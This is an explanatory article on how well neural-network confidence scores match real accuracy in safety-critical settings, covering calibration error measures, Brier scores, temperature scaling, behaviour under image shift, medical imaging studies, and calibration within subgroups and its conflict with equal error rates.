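# Calibration of neural-network confidence in safety-critical use: where it fails and how the failures are measured

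## What a confidence score claims and how the claim is checked

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as chest X-rays by disease, or views from a car's camera into pedestrian, cyclist or empty road. A neural-network classifier usually gives a confidence with each answer, which is the probability it assigns to the class it predicts. A yes/no risk model, such as one that estimates a patient's chance of heart disease within ten years, instead gives the predicted probability of the event. Calibration is the agreement between these probabilities and how often the predicted outcomes occur. If a classifier is calibrated, about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct.

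Calibration matters most when a network's confidence determines who or what handles a case. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) wrote that a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its detection network is unsure about an obstruction, and that an automated diagnosis system should pass control to a doctor when its confidence is low. Passing a case to a person or a fallback system when confidence is below a threshold is called deferral, which does not catch errors that the network makes with high confidence. Many networks are roughly calibrated on average but miscalibrated on rare classes, some groups of people, or inputs unlike their training data. Researchers disagree about whether good average calibration is enough for safety-critical use and, if not, what to require instead.

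### From logits to probabilities

The last layer of a classifying network produces one raw score for each class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises the constant e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k. With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, so the network predicts the first class with a confidence of 93.6%.

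The results are always positive and add up to one, so they look like probabilities whether or not they match any observed frequency. For example, doubling the three logits to 8, 2 and 0 raises confidence to 99.7% and lowers the implied chance of error from about one in 16 to about one in 360. The predicted class stays the same, and doubling the logits in every case would leave the network's accuracy unchanged. Test-set accuracy therefore cannot be used to determine which figure is right, if either is, and finding out requires comparing confidence with outcomes.

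### Several things called calibration

Weather forecasters were comparing stated probabilities with observed frequencies long before neural networks existed. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song et al., 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were somewhat too low. A single forecast of 45% could not have shown this, because it is compatible with either outcome. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the definition that is now standard. Forecasts are well calibrated if, among all the days with a forecast probability close to a given value, the proportion on which it rained agrees with that value.

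For a network with many classes there is more than one way to carry this over. Guo and colleagues consider only the top prediction. Among all cases with confidence p, a fraction p should be correct:

P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

Classwise calibration applies the same test to the probability of each class separately, including classes the network did not pick. Suppose a network gives a scan 60% for a cyst, 25% for healthy tissue and 15% for a tumour. The top-prediction test uses only the 60%, while the classwise test also checks whether 15% of the scans given 15% for a tumour show one, and a doctor may care about that figure most. Full multiclass calibration, the strictest form, requires the whole list of probabilities to match the mix of true classes among cases that receive that same list.

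A classifier can pass the top-prediction test and still be miscalibrated for individual classes. A skin-lesion classifier might answer "mole" and "melanoma" equally often, each time at 90% confidence. If it is right 96% of the time when it answers "mole" and 84% when it answers "melanoma", it passes, since 90% of its answers are correct. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) describes a classifier that passes even though its confidence is badly wrong for every class it predicts. The choice of test can also change which correction looks best. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) reports that a correction that fits one number for the whole network did better on the top prediction than one with separate numbers for each class, but worse on per-class measures.

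Medical statisticians often begin with a much weaker requirement, calibration in the large, which means that the average predicted risk should equal the overall event rate. A model that gives 1,000 patients an average risk of 12% passes if 120 of them have the event, regardless of which patients they are. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) ranks this as the weakest of four levels. The second level also requires that predictions not be too extreme or too moderate overall. The third is Dawid's kind of agreement, where 10 in 100 patients given a 10% risk have the event. The fourth requires predicted risk to match observed frequency for every possible combination of patient characteristics, a goal the paper calls utopian.

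### Expected calibration error and the reliability diagram

Confidence varies continuously, so hardly any two cases share exactly the same value. The usual remedy is to sort cases into bins of similar confidence and compare averages. In each bin the calibration gap is average confidence minus the fraction correct, so a positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

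ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |confₘ − accₘ|

In the formula, nₘ is the number of cases in bin m, N is the total number of cases, confₘ is the bin's average confidence, and accₘ is its accuracy. An example with 300 cases shows the arithmetic.

| Cases in bin | Average confidence | Number right | Calibration gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.95 | 90 | +0.05 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 60 | +0.15 | 0.050 |
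| 100 | 0.55 | 55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The ECE is about 0.067, meaning that the gap between confidence and accuracy averages 6.7 percentage points. Average confidence over all 300 cases is 75% and accuracy is 68.3%, so the error in the large is also 6.7 points. The two agree only because no bin is underconfident. If 90 of the cases at 0.75 had been right instead of 60, the ECE would still be 0.067, but the error in the large would be half as big and have the opposite sign. ECE averages the absolute gaps, so overconfidence in one bin cannot cancel underconfidence in another, though the two can still cancel within a bin.

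A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with stated confidence on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical. Perfectly calibrated bins lie on the diagonal, and overconfident bins lie below it. In the example, the bin at 0.95 would lie slightly below the diagonal, the one at 0.75 well below it, and the one at 0.55 on it. Guo and colleagues caution that the diagram alone does not show how many cases each bin holds, so a large departure from the diagonal may reflect only a handful of cases.

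Some analysts use bins of equal width and others use bins with equal numbers of cases, and the results can differ. When Silva Filho and colleagues regrouped the 1920 rain forecasts into just two bins, too much of the pattern disappeared. If bins are very narrow, each may hold so few cases that chance alone creates a gap between confidence and observed frequency, which tends to raise ECE for a well-calibrated model.

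### Why calibration alone is not enough

A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated, as Dawid pointed out, but the forecasts are useless for deciding when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a model that gave each of the 300 cases above a confidence of 68.3% would have an ECE of zero, but it would not help decide which cases to defer, since any threshold would either let all of them through or send all of them to a person.

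Scores that penalize this trick go back to *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), by Brier of the US Weather Bureau. The Brier score compares the probability given to each possible outcome with 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. It sums the squared differences for each forecast, then averages the sums over all forecasts. The original scale runs from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions, and the ten forecasts scored 0.19. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time, the best possible constant forecast, would have scored 0.42.

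For yes/no events it is now common to halve the score, so that it runs from 0 to 1. On that scale, if an event has a true probability q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call such a score proper, meaning that nobody can improve it on average by stating anything other than the true probability. Brier wanted a way of checking forecasts that gave forecasters no reason to hedge. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, is also proper, and neural networks are commonly trained on it. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the true outcome approaches zero.

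In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, writes the result as

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared calibration gap, so despite its name, a larger value means worse calibration. Resolution is the average squared difference between the frequency observed at each stated probability and the overall frequency. A larger value is better because it means the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is.

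If the event is "the prediction was right", the overconfident network's Brier score over the 300 cases is 0.0083 − 0.0239 + 0.2164 = 0.2008. The model that always gives 68.3% has zero reliability penalty and zero resolution, so it scores 0.2164. The overconfident network has the better Brier score but the worse ECE. Choosing between the two on ECE alone would favor the model that gives easy and hard cases the same confidence. A good Brier score doesn't show that a model is well calibrated either, because strong resolution can offset sizeable calibration gaps.

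### What a wrong confidence costs

Calibration affects safety through the threshold at which a system defers to a human. Suppose a missed error costs 50 times as much as a human review. If the system acts on its own with a probability p of being right, the expected cost is 50 × (1 − p) reviews. This is less than the cost of one review only when p is above 0.98. C. K. Chow published the general rule in 1970, and Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) state it in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. If a review costs a fraction c of what an error costs, the system should defer whenever the highest class probability is at most 1 − c. The calculation assumes that every review costs the same and leaves no errors, which overstates how reliable reviewers are.

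If the network is overconfident and cases given 98% are right only 93% of the time, the expected loss from acting on them is equivalent to 50 × 0.07 = 3.5 reviews per case instead of 1. In 1,000 such cases, there are 70 errors instead of the 20 expected from the confidence scores. Nobody reviews these cases, so the deferral process doesn't reveal the extra errors.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can be very small even when a model is overconfident in some cases. If confidence exceeds accuracy by five percentage points in a tenth of cases and matches it in the rest, the ECE is only 0.005, which most people would consider excellent.

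By the same argument, a single fixed threshold needs little calibration. Charoenphakdee and colleagues observe that with a threshold of 80%, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%, because the decision is the same. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey of models that can decline to answer, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) likewise note that scores need only fall on the correct side of the threshold, and that ranking cases correctly is often sufficient. This is a fair objection to demanding calibration at every level of confidence, but it is much weaker when the harm of an error relative to a review can change. If one error becomes as bad as 10 reviews, the right threshold moves to 90%. An operator with calibrated probabilities can simply move the threshold, but with uncalibrated scores, as Silva Filho and colleagues point out, someone has to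 work out a new one from data each time.

A large real example comes from medicine, though it concerns risk models rather than image classifiers. Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk on the records of 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The models ranked patients almost equally well. Their AUC, the chance that a patient who has the event receives a higher predicted risk than one who does not, was 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2-2011. A buyer who compared only AUC would have chosen NICE Framingham, the model that selects nearly twice as many men. Such a buyer may have no calibration results to compare, because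 studies of medical machine-learning models omit calibration more often than any other performance measure, according to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk scores in heart surgery.

### Errors that cancel

All the measures so far compare averages over cases with similar confidence, so opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose a network gives 1,000 cases a confidence of 90%. Half come from a group in which it is right 98% of the time and half from a group in which it is right 82% of the time, so it gets 490 + 410 = 900 cases right. Its calibration gap and ECE are both zero, and its point on the reliability diagram lies on the diagonal. Yet the network is underconfident by 8 points in the first group and overconfident by 8 points in the second.

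Giving every case a score of 90% hides the difference between the two groups and makes it harder to decide which cases to review. Suppose an error costs as much as 10 reviews, so that acting without review is worthwhile only above 90% confidence. Acting on all 1,000 cases leads to 100 errors, which cost as much as reviewing every case, so the score gives no reason to prefer either option. An operator who knew the true accuracy for each group would act on the 500 cases at 98%, where the 10 errors cost as much as 100 reviews, and review the other 500, for a total cost of 600 reviews. Acting on everything also harms the groups unequally, because 90 of the 100 errors fall on the group with lower accuracy.

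Statisticians call this loss grouping loss. It raises the Brier score, but the increase is visible only by comparison with a model that separates the two groups. Murphy's three terms, computed from the stated probabilities alone, do not reveal the loss. To find it, someone has to record which group each case belongs to and check calibration within each group. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) likewise notes that a forecaster can be calibrated over a whole population but uncalibrated for women or for men.

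In real data, calibration errors in different groups rarely cancel out completely. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) measured the gap between confidence and accuracy for a model built from decision trees, across survey respondents grouped by ethnicity and education. The model was overconfident in every group, by between 1.7 and 11.6 percentage points. The gap was largest among college-educated Hispanic respondents. An overall figure would have shown that the model was overconfident, but not that the problem was several times larger for some groups than for others.

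Calibration can be required within groups, but someone has to choose the groups. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) covers the possible choices with one formula, which requires the stated probabilities to be correct among cases that share the same prediction and the same value of an extra attribute A. If A is empty, this is ordinary calibration over the whole population. If A is everything known about the case, each individual's probability has to be right, which is the level Van Calster and colleagues call utopian. Age, sex, hospital and scanner, alone or in combination, fall between these extremes, and each added attribute leaves fewer cases in each group for checking calibration.

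## The case for checking and correcting calibration on average

The least demanding position is that confidence need only match accuracy on average over the whole population of cases. Developers measure the gap between the two on labelled cases held out from training, then usually correct it with temperature scaling, which divides all of the network's logits by one fitted number. This method can work with a few hundred labelled cases, never changes the predicted class, and has repeatedly removed most of the average calibration error. It also doesn't require a record of anyone's age, sex or hospital, which a dataset may not contain.

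Theory also supports correcting calibration on average. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, show that under a proper score, a network's calibration error equals the amount by which the best possible adjustment of its outputs would lower its loss. The rest of the loss reflects how poorly the outputs separate the classes, and no adjustment can reduce it. The paper therefore recommends training for separation alone and correcting calibration afterwards. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) reports a compatible result for a simplified model, in which choosing the version with the fewest errors and then applying temperature scaling gave the best accuracy and a calibration error of around 0.1%. If this holds generally, miscalibration is a poor reason to reject an otherwise good network, since it is the easiest fault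 to repair.

### Why training produces overconfidence

Research from 2005 had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes/no tasks. In an influential 2017 paper, Guo and colleagues reported, to their surprise, that this was no longer true. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network designed in 1998 had an ECE of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet, a much more accurate type of network, had an ECE of 16.53%, and its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

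Their explanation starts with log loss, the score that training is designed to minimize. Suppose a training example has logits of 4, 2 and 0, and the first class is correct. The network gives that class a probability of 0.87, for a log loss of 0.14. Doubling the logits leaves the prediction unchanged, but it raises the probability to 0.98 and cuts the loss to 0.02. So once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) describes the extreme case. If a model can get every training example right, no finite weights minimize log loss, so the weights grow without limit as training continues.

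On new cases, however, the network makes some errors, and larger logits increase the loss from each error. Suppose that 87% of new cases with these logits belong to the first class and the rest to the second. Their average log loss is 0.40 with the original logits and 0.54 with the doubled ones. When Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-100, log loss on the test images also got worse late in training, even as the error rate fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who chooses the most accurate version of such a network will get an overconfident one.

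ECE was also higher in deeper and wider networks, and in those trained with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though Guo and colleagues did not claim that these features cause miscalibration. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) add that in simpler models that theorists can analyze exactly, calibration does not steadily worsen as the number of parameters grows. Overfitting to log loss explains the miscalibration of 2017 networks well, but it does not imply that every large network will be overconfident.

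### How temperature scaling works

With a temperature T, the softmax formula becomes

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The procedure has four steps.

1. Train the network and freeze its weights.
2. Run it on held-out labelled cases and save the logits.
3. Find the T that gives the lowest average log loss on those cases.
4. In use, divide the logits of every new case by that T before applying softmax.

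For the logits 4, 2 and 0, three temperatures give these results:

| Temperature | Scaled logits | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 0 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0003 |
| 1 (no change) | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and a temperature below 1 raises it. Neither changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear correction of the logits that never changes a predicted class. A developer who has tested a network's accuracy does not need to retest it after fitting a temperature.

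They also show that the third step is easy. The loss is a convex function of 1/T, so it has a single lowest point as long as the network gets at least one held-out case wrong. If the network gets them all right, the fit drives the temperature towards zero and every confidence towards 100%. This can happen by luck when the held-out set is small. A network that is right 98% of the time has more than a one in three chance of making no errors on 50 cases. One safeguard is to forbid temperatures below 1, but then an underconfident network can't be corrected.

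The fit also treats each label as the only correct answer. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when people disagree about what an image shows, as doctors often do.

Guo and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the method for calibration. Mattei and Loureiro trace it to the statistician D. R. Cox, who in 1958 used the same single parameter to test whether yes/no forecasts varied too much or too little. Medical researchers still use versions of that test.

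### Other corrections and the evidence for a simple one

Platt scaling, an older method for yes/no models, fits two numbers. It multiplies the logit by the first and adds the second before converting the result to a probability. The added number can correct predicted risks that are consistently too high or too low, but it can also push cases across the 50% line and change their predicted class. Isotonic regression fits a step function from stated to corrected probabilities. The function can take any shape that never decreases, so it has more freedom to fit chance patterns in the held-out data. Matrix scaling extends Platt's idea to many classes by computing each corrected logit from all the original logits, which takes 10,100 parameters for 100 classes.

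Guo and colleagues compared these methods on 19 combinations of network and dataset. Five of them show the range of results, given here as ECE in percent:

| Network and data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression | Matrix scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 16.53 | 1.26 | 4.99 | 25.49 |
| ResNet-50, bird species (200 classes) | 9.19 | 1.85 | 5.22 | 21.13 |
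| ResNet-152, ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 5.48 | 1.86 | 4.77 | did not converge |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 4.60 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Text network, Reuters news (8 classes) | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 1.58 |

Temperature scaling lowered ECE in 18 of the 19 cases. The exception was the Reuters network, which was already well calibrated. When Guo and colleagues fitted a separate multiplier for each class, the multipliers were nearly equal, and they concluded that miscalibration is "intrinsically low dimensional". If so, most of the average error is a uniform excess of confidence that can be removed by adjusting a single number.

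Medical image classifiers have shown similar gains. *Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification with Swin Transformer and Clinical Metadata Fusion* (2026) reports that ECE fell from 0.0518 to 0.0091. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) cites an earlier study by the same team on cervical cell images, in which ECE fell by 85% to 95% for every architecture tested.

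The method also needs little data. In *Auditing Routing Entropy as an Uncertainty Signal in Attention-Residual Transformers* (2026), fitting the temperature on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images gave an ECE of 0.0106. Using only 250 images raised the ECE to 0.0244, which is still small.

Average recalibration is well supported for image networks, but a much larger comparison shows that a single temperature is not always the best way to do it. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) tested dozens of corrections on nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset, and ranked them by how much they improved the Brier score. On multiclass image tasks, most corrections did better than leaving the network uncorrected. Plain matrix scaling barely improved on a single temperature, but a version with penalties suited to the number of classes and cases came first. Isotonic regression did worse than smoother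 methods. On yes/no tasks that used tables of data and older kinds of model, no method consistently beat leaving the model uncorrected.

### From overconfidence to underconfidence

Within a few years, newer networks no longer fitted the 2017 pattern. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 2021) tested 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Some of the newest and most accurate, including Vision Transformers, were among the best calibrated, both before and after temperature scaling. They also stayed better calibrated on corrupted images. Neither model size nor the amount of pretraining (earlier training on a large general dataset) fully explained the difference. In one family, pretraining on 300 times as many images barely changed ECE after temperature scaling. Minderer and colleagues suspected that architecture mattered most.

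They also found that the number of bins could determine whether more accurate networks within one family appeared better or worse calibrated. Small differences in ECE between networks therefore deserve little weight.

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that newer image networks were more accurate than earlier ones but had higher ECE, because they were underconfident. They compared three earlier networks (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on photographs from ImageNet, and used a tenth of the validation images to fit the corrections. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.038. The pattern held with 15, 25 and 50 bins.

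Temperature scaling removed most of this error, lowering ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016, slightly below the 0.021 that the Vision Transformer reached after the same correction. Isotonic regression and a method based on smooth curves did even better on these familiar images. Temperature scaling barely changed the Swin Transformer's ECE.

Older designs can be underconfident too. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) found underconfidence in a Vision Transformer and an ordinary ResNet-50 that classified brain tumours on MRI scans. Temperature scaling, with an average temperature of 0.62, cut their ECE from about 0.07 to 0.02 without changing accuracy. *Beyond Accuracy* found that five large pretrained models for forecasting time series tended to be neither overconfident nor underconfident. Developers can no longer guess the direction of the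 error just because a network is large and modern, which strengthens the case for measuring it.

### When the images change

Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out cases and the cases in use come from the same source. Hekler and colleagues tested corrections without this assumption, fitting them on ordinary ImageNet photographs and applying them unchanged to three collections that differed from them. ImageNet-C adds 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and compression, at five levels of severity. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 newer photographs gathered by the original procedure. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 natural photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong.

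Without correction, the earlier networks became more overconfident as the corruption worsened, and their ECE rose. The newer networks also lost accuracy, but their ECE fell. On ImageNet-V2, it fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the earlier networks' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. On ImageNet-A, the newer networks' ECE stayed roughly stable, and ConvNeXt's fell slightly. Hekler and colleagues explain that a shift usually raises confidence relative to accuracy, which offset these networks' initial underconfidence. Because the lower ECE came from two opposing errors, it is weak evidence that the networks' confidence reflected the greater difficulty of the images.

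Recalibration can upset this balance. An underconfident network gets a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence on every image, including corrupted ones on which it was no longer underconfident. At the two highest levels of corruption, every correction made EVA's calibration worse. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at level four and by 0.034 at level five. EVA's calibration also got worse on ImageNet-V2, a fairly mild shift. ConvNeXt's improved there but got worse on ImageNet-A, while ResNet's and the Vision Transformer's improved on both. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (Zhang, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in chest X-ray networks. Temperatures fitted at one hospital system raised confidence in wrong answers at another, while ECE barely changed.

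Recalibration can still be useful under shift despite these failures. Even after recalibration, the newer networks generally had lower ECE on shifted images than the earlier ones did. But a good result on held-out data is a poor guide to whether the same temperature will help or harm once the images change.

### A different ranking on medical images

Hekler and colleagues then fine-tuned four of the pretrained networks, which means they continued training them, on four medical datasets: 780 breast ultrasound images, 5,586 chest X-rays of children, 10,015 images of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans. The ranking changed, and on these tasks the type of architecture mattered more than its age. ResNet and ConvNeXt, both convolutional networks (they build up an image from small local patterns), were more accurate and better calibrated than the Vision Transformer and BEiT on all four datasets.

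Recalibration helped about as much on skin lesions as on ordinary photographs, but less on the other three datasets. Temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable corrections, ahead of the more flexible methods that had done best on ImageNet. A shortage of held-out cases could explain this for the 780 ultrasound images, but is unlikely to explain it for the retinal scans.

The newer networks also lost their earlier robustness to shift. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin images in 15 ways, ECE rose along with the error rate in every architecture, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They infer that the earlier robustness came from pretraining on vast numbers of similar photographs rather than from the architecture. That is plausible, but the six ImageNet networks differed in architecture, pretraining and other details, and the study did not separate the effects of these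 differences. Hekler and colleagues still recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling where calibration matters. A hospital would be safer measuring calibration on its own kind of images, because a ranking from ImageNet may not carry over.

### One temperature and opposite errors

The main objection to this position is that a single temperature moves every confidence in the same direction. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) observe in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* that some cases need more confidence and others less, and they propose predicting a separate temperature for each input.

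Suppose a two-class network serves two groups of equal size. In group A it is 95% confident and right 85% of the time. In group B it is 70% confident and right 80% of the time. Group A alone would need a temperature of 1.70, and group B alone would need 0.61. Fitting one temperature to both gives 1.38, with these results:

| Group | Accuracy | Confidence before | Gap before | Confidence after | Gap after |
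|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 95% | +10 points | 89% | +4 points |
| B | 80% | 70% | −10 points | 65% | −15 points |

The ECE falls only from 10 points to 9.8. Calibration improves in group A, but the network becomes even more underconfident in group B, which would send more of that group's cases for unnecessary review.

Isotonic regression could fix this example, because the two groups have different scores and the more confident group is also more accurate. It could not fix the earlier example, where both groups get 90% confidence but differ in accuracy, because a correction that uses only the score cannot distinguish them. Corrections fitted to the average can therefore look better than they are for particular groups. In *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), which also tests a method for calibrating many subgroups at once, Platt scaling was especially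 effective at lowering ECE but gave mixed results on the worst-group error.

Defenders of average calibration reply that finer corrections need data that a developer may not have. *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence* (2020) finds that when a method fits one temperature per class and the temperatures can vary freely, the number of labelled cases required grows in proportion to the number of classes. If 250 cases are enough for one temperature, 40 separate groups would need 10,000, and cases for the rarest groups would be the hardest to collect. With too few cases, a separate correction may fit chance differences and leave a group worse calibrated than the shared correction would.

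The single temperature can also be fitted to the scores that matter most. *Calibrating Where It Matters* (2024) does this for a skin-cancer classifier, using only the images that the network rates as more likely benign than malignant, because the possible thresholds for action lie in that range.

A shortage of data can justify using one temperature for everyone at a clinic with 300 labelled scans, but the argument is much weaker for a company with 300,000. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, show that with suitable penalties, richer corrections can outperform a single temperature even when calibration data are limited. Their method adjusts for differences between classes, but it cannot distinguish patients with the same logits. A shortage of data is also no reason to think that the errors left in each group are small.

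## The case for calibration within every identifiable group

Under a stricter standard, a score that guides decisions about people or cases should mean the same thing in every subgroup identifiable from the data. If a model estimates a 65-year-old woman's risk of heart disease at 20%, then about 20% of women with that score should develop it, and the same should be true of people over 60 and of women over 60 at her hospital. A multicalibrated model is calibrated, within a tolerance, in every subgroup of a specified collection, including subgroups that overlap.

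Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced calibration within every identifiable group in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They argue that checking a few large groups is not enough, because errors can cancel out within a group just as they can in the whole population. Suppose people in a disadvantaged community repay loans less often than average, and a lender's model scores each of them at the community's average repayment rate. The model is calibrated for the community, but the lender turns away members who would have repaid. If recorded attributes identify those members, requiring calibration among them raises their scores.

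The requirement cannot cover every conceivable group, because once outcomes are known, anyone can assemble a group of people whose scores were too low. Only perfect predictions would be calibrated for all such groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore require calibration only for groups that a simple rule could identify beforehand, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree. The attributes need not be sensitive ones like race, so a group could be the scans from one type of scanner.

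### How the algorithm works

The definition takes a collection of groups and a tolerance α. For every group S in the collection and every score v, it requires

|v − average true probability among members of S with score v| ≤ α

It exempts up to a fraction α of each group, since some scores belong to very few people. The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reaches this state through repeated small corrections:

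1. Start with the predictions of an existing model, or with 50% for everyone.
2. Divide the scores into narrow levels. The cases in one group at one score level form a cell. Ignore very small cells.
3. Find a cell where the average prediction differs from the observed frequency by more than the tolerance, and shift every prediction in the cell by the difference. Cut off any result below 0 or above 1.
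4. Repeat until no such cell remains.

The implementation in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) stores its corrections in a list so that it can apply them, in order, to new cases.

Suppose that women over 60 with scores near 30% make up 5% of all cases. Their average prediction is 0.30, but 45% of them have the event. The calibration gap is −0.15, so the algorithm adds 0.15 to each of their predictions. To see what this does to the mean squared error (the Brier score on its 0-to-1 scale), let y be the outcome, p the prediction and d the shift. Within the cell,

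mean of (y − p − d)² = mean of (y − p)² − 2d × mean of (y − p) + d²

Both d and the mean of (y − p) are 0.15, so the mean squared error in the cell falls by 0.15², or 0.0225. The cell holds 5% of the cases, so the mean squared error over all cases falls by 0.05 × 0.0225 = 0.001125. In general, each step lowers the overall mean squared error by the cell's share of the cases times the squared gap. Limiting predictions to the range from 0 to 1 can lower this error further but cannot raise it, because every outcome is 0 or 1.

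One correction can undo another. Raising the scores of women over 60 also raises the average score at their hospital, and it moves the women to a new score level, where they join different cells. The algorithm may therefore return to the same group many times, but the number of corrections is limited. If everyone starts with a score of 50%, the mean squared error starts at 0.25, and it cannot fall below zero. If every corrected cell holds at least 1% of the cases and has a gap of more than 0.05, each correction reduces the error by more than 0.000025, so there can be at most 10,000 corrections.

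By the same argument, calibrating a model within groups need not make it less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any model has a multicalibrated version whose squared error is higher by at most a small amount proportional to the tolerance. If the corrections change the predictions a lot, the error falls. These guarantees assume enough data to estimate the frequency in each cell, which is often hard to get in practice.

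### Calibrated groups with unequal error rates

A score that is calibrated within groups generally cannot produce the same error rates in every group if the event is more common in one group than in another, although many people would also expect this of a fair score. In this example, a model gives everyone a risk of either 80% or 20%, and a clinic follows up only those at 80%.

| | Group A | Group B |
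|---|---|---|
| People with a score of 80% | 500 | 100 |
| People with a score of 20% | 500 | 900 |
| People who have the event | 500 | 260 |
| Missed events | 100 of 500 (20%) | 180 of 260 (69%) |
| False alarms | 100 of 500 (20%) | 20 of 740 (3%) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, yet the clinic misses 20% of the events in group A and 69% in group B. It could lower the miss rate in group B to 20% by also following up 640 randomly chosen people from the 900 in that group with low scores. But then it would raise a false alarm for 72% of the people in group B who never have the event.

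*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) proves that the conflict is general. Let b be the share of a group that has the event. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to b. Now suppose that people without the event have the same average score x in both groups, and that people with the event have the same average score y in both. Then in each group

(1 − b)x + by = b, or equivalently (1 − b)x = b(1 − y)

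If b differs between the groups, the same x and y can satisfy both equations only when x = 0 and y = 1, which means the model predicts every outcome perfectly. An imperfect model's score can therefore have both calibration and equal averages only if the groups have the same base rate.

A similar equation governs yes/no decisions, which *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) examines for tools that predict whether offenders will reoffend. If v is the fraction of flagged people who have the event, then

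false-alarm rate = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − miss rate)

If two groups have the same v but different base rates, as in the table, they cannot have both the same false-alarm rate and the same miss rate unless v is 1 or nobody with the event is flagged.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues choose calibration over equal error rates. They imagine a forecaster who, for ten days, gives one city an 80% chance of rain each day and another city a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in the first city and on two in the second. The mayor of the first city could complain that its sunny days had gloomier forecasts than the second city's. But the forecaster did nothing wrong, because nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

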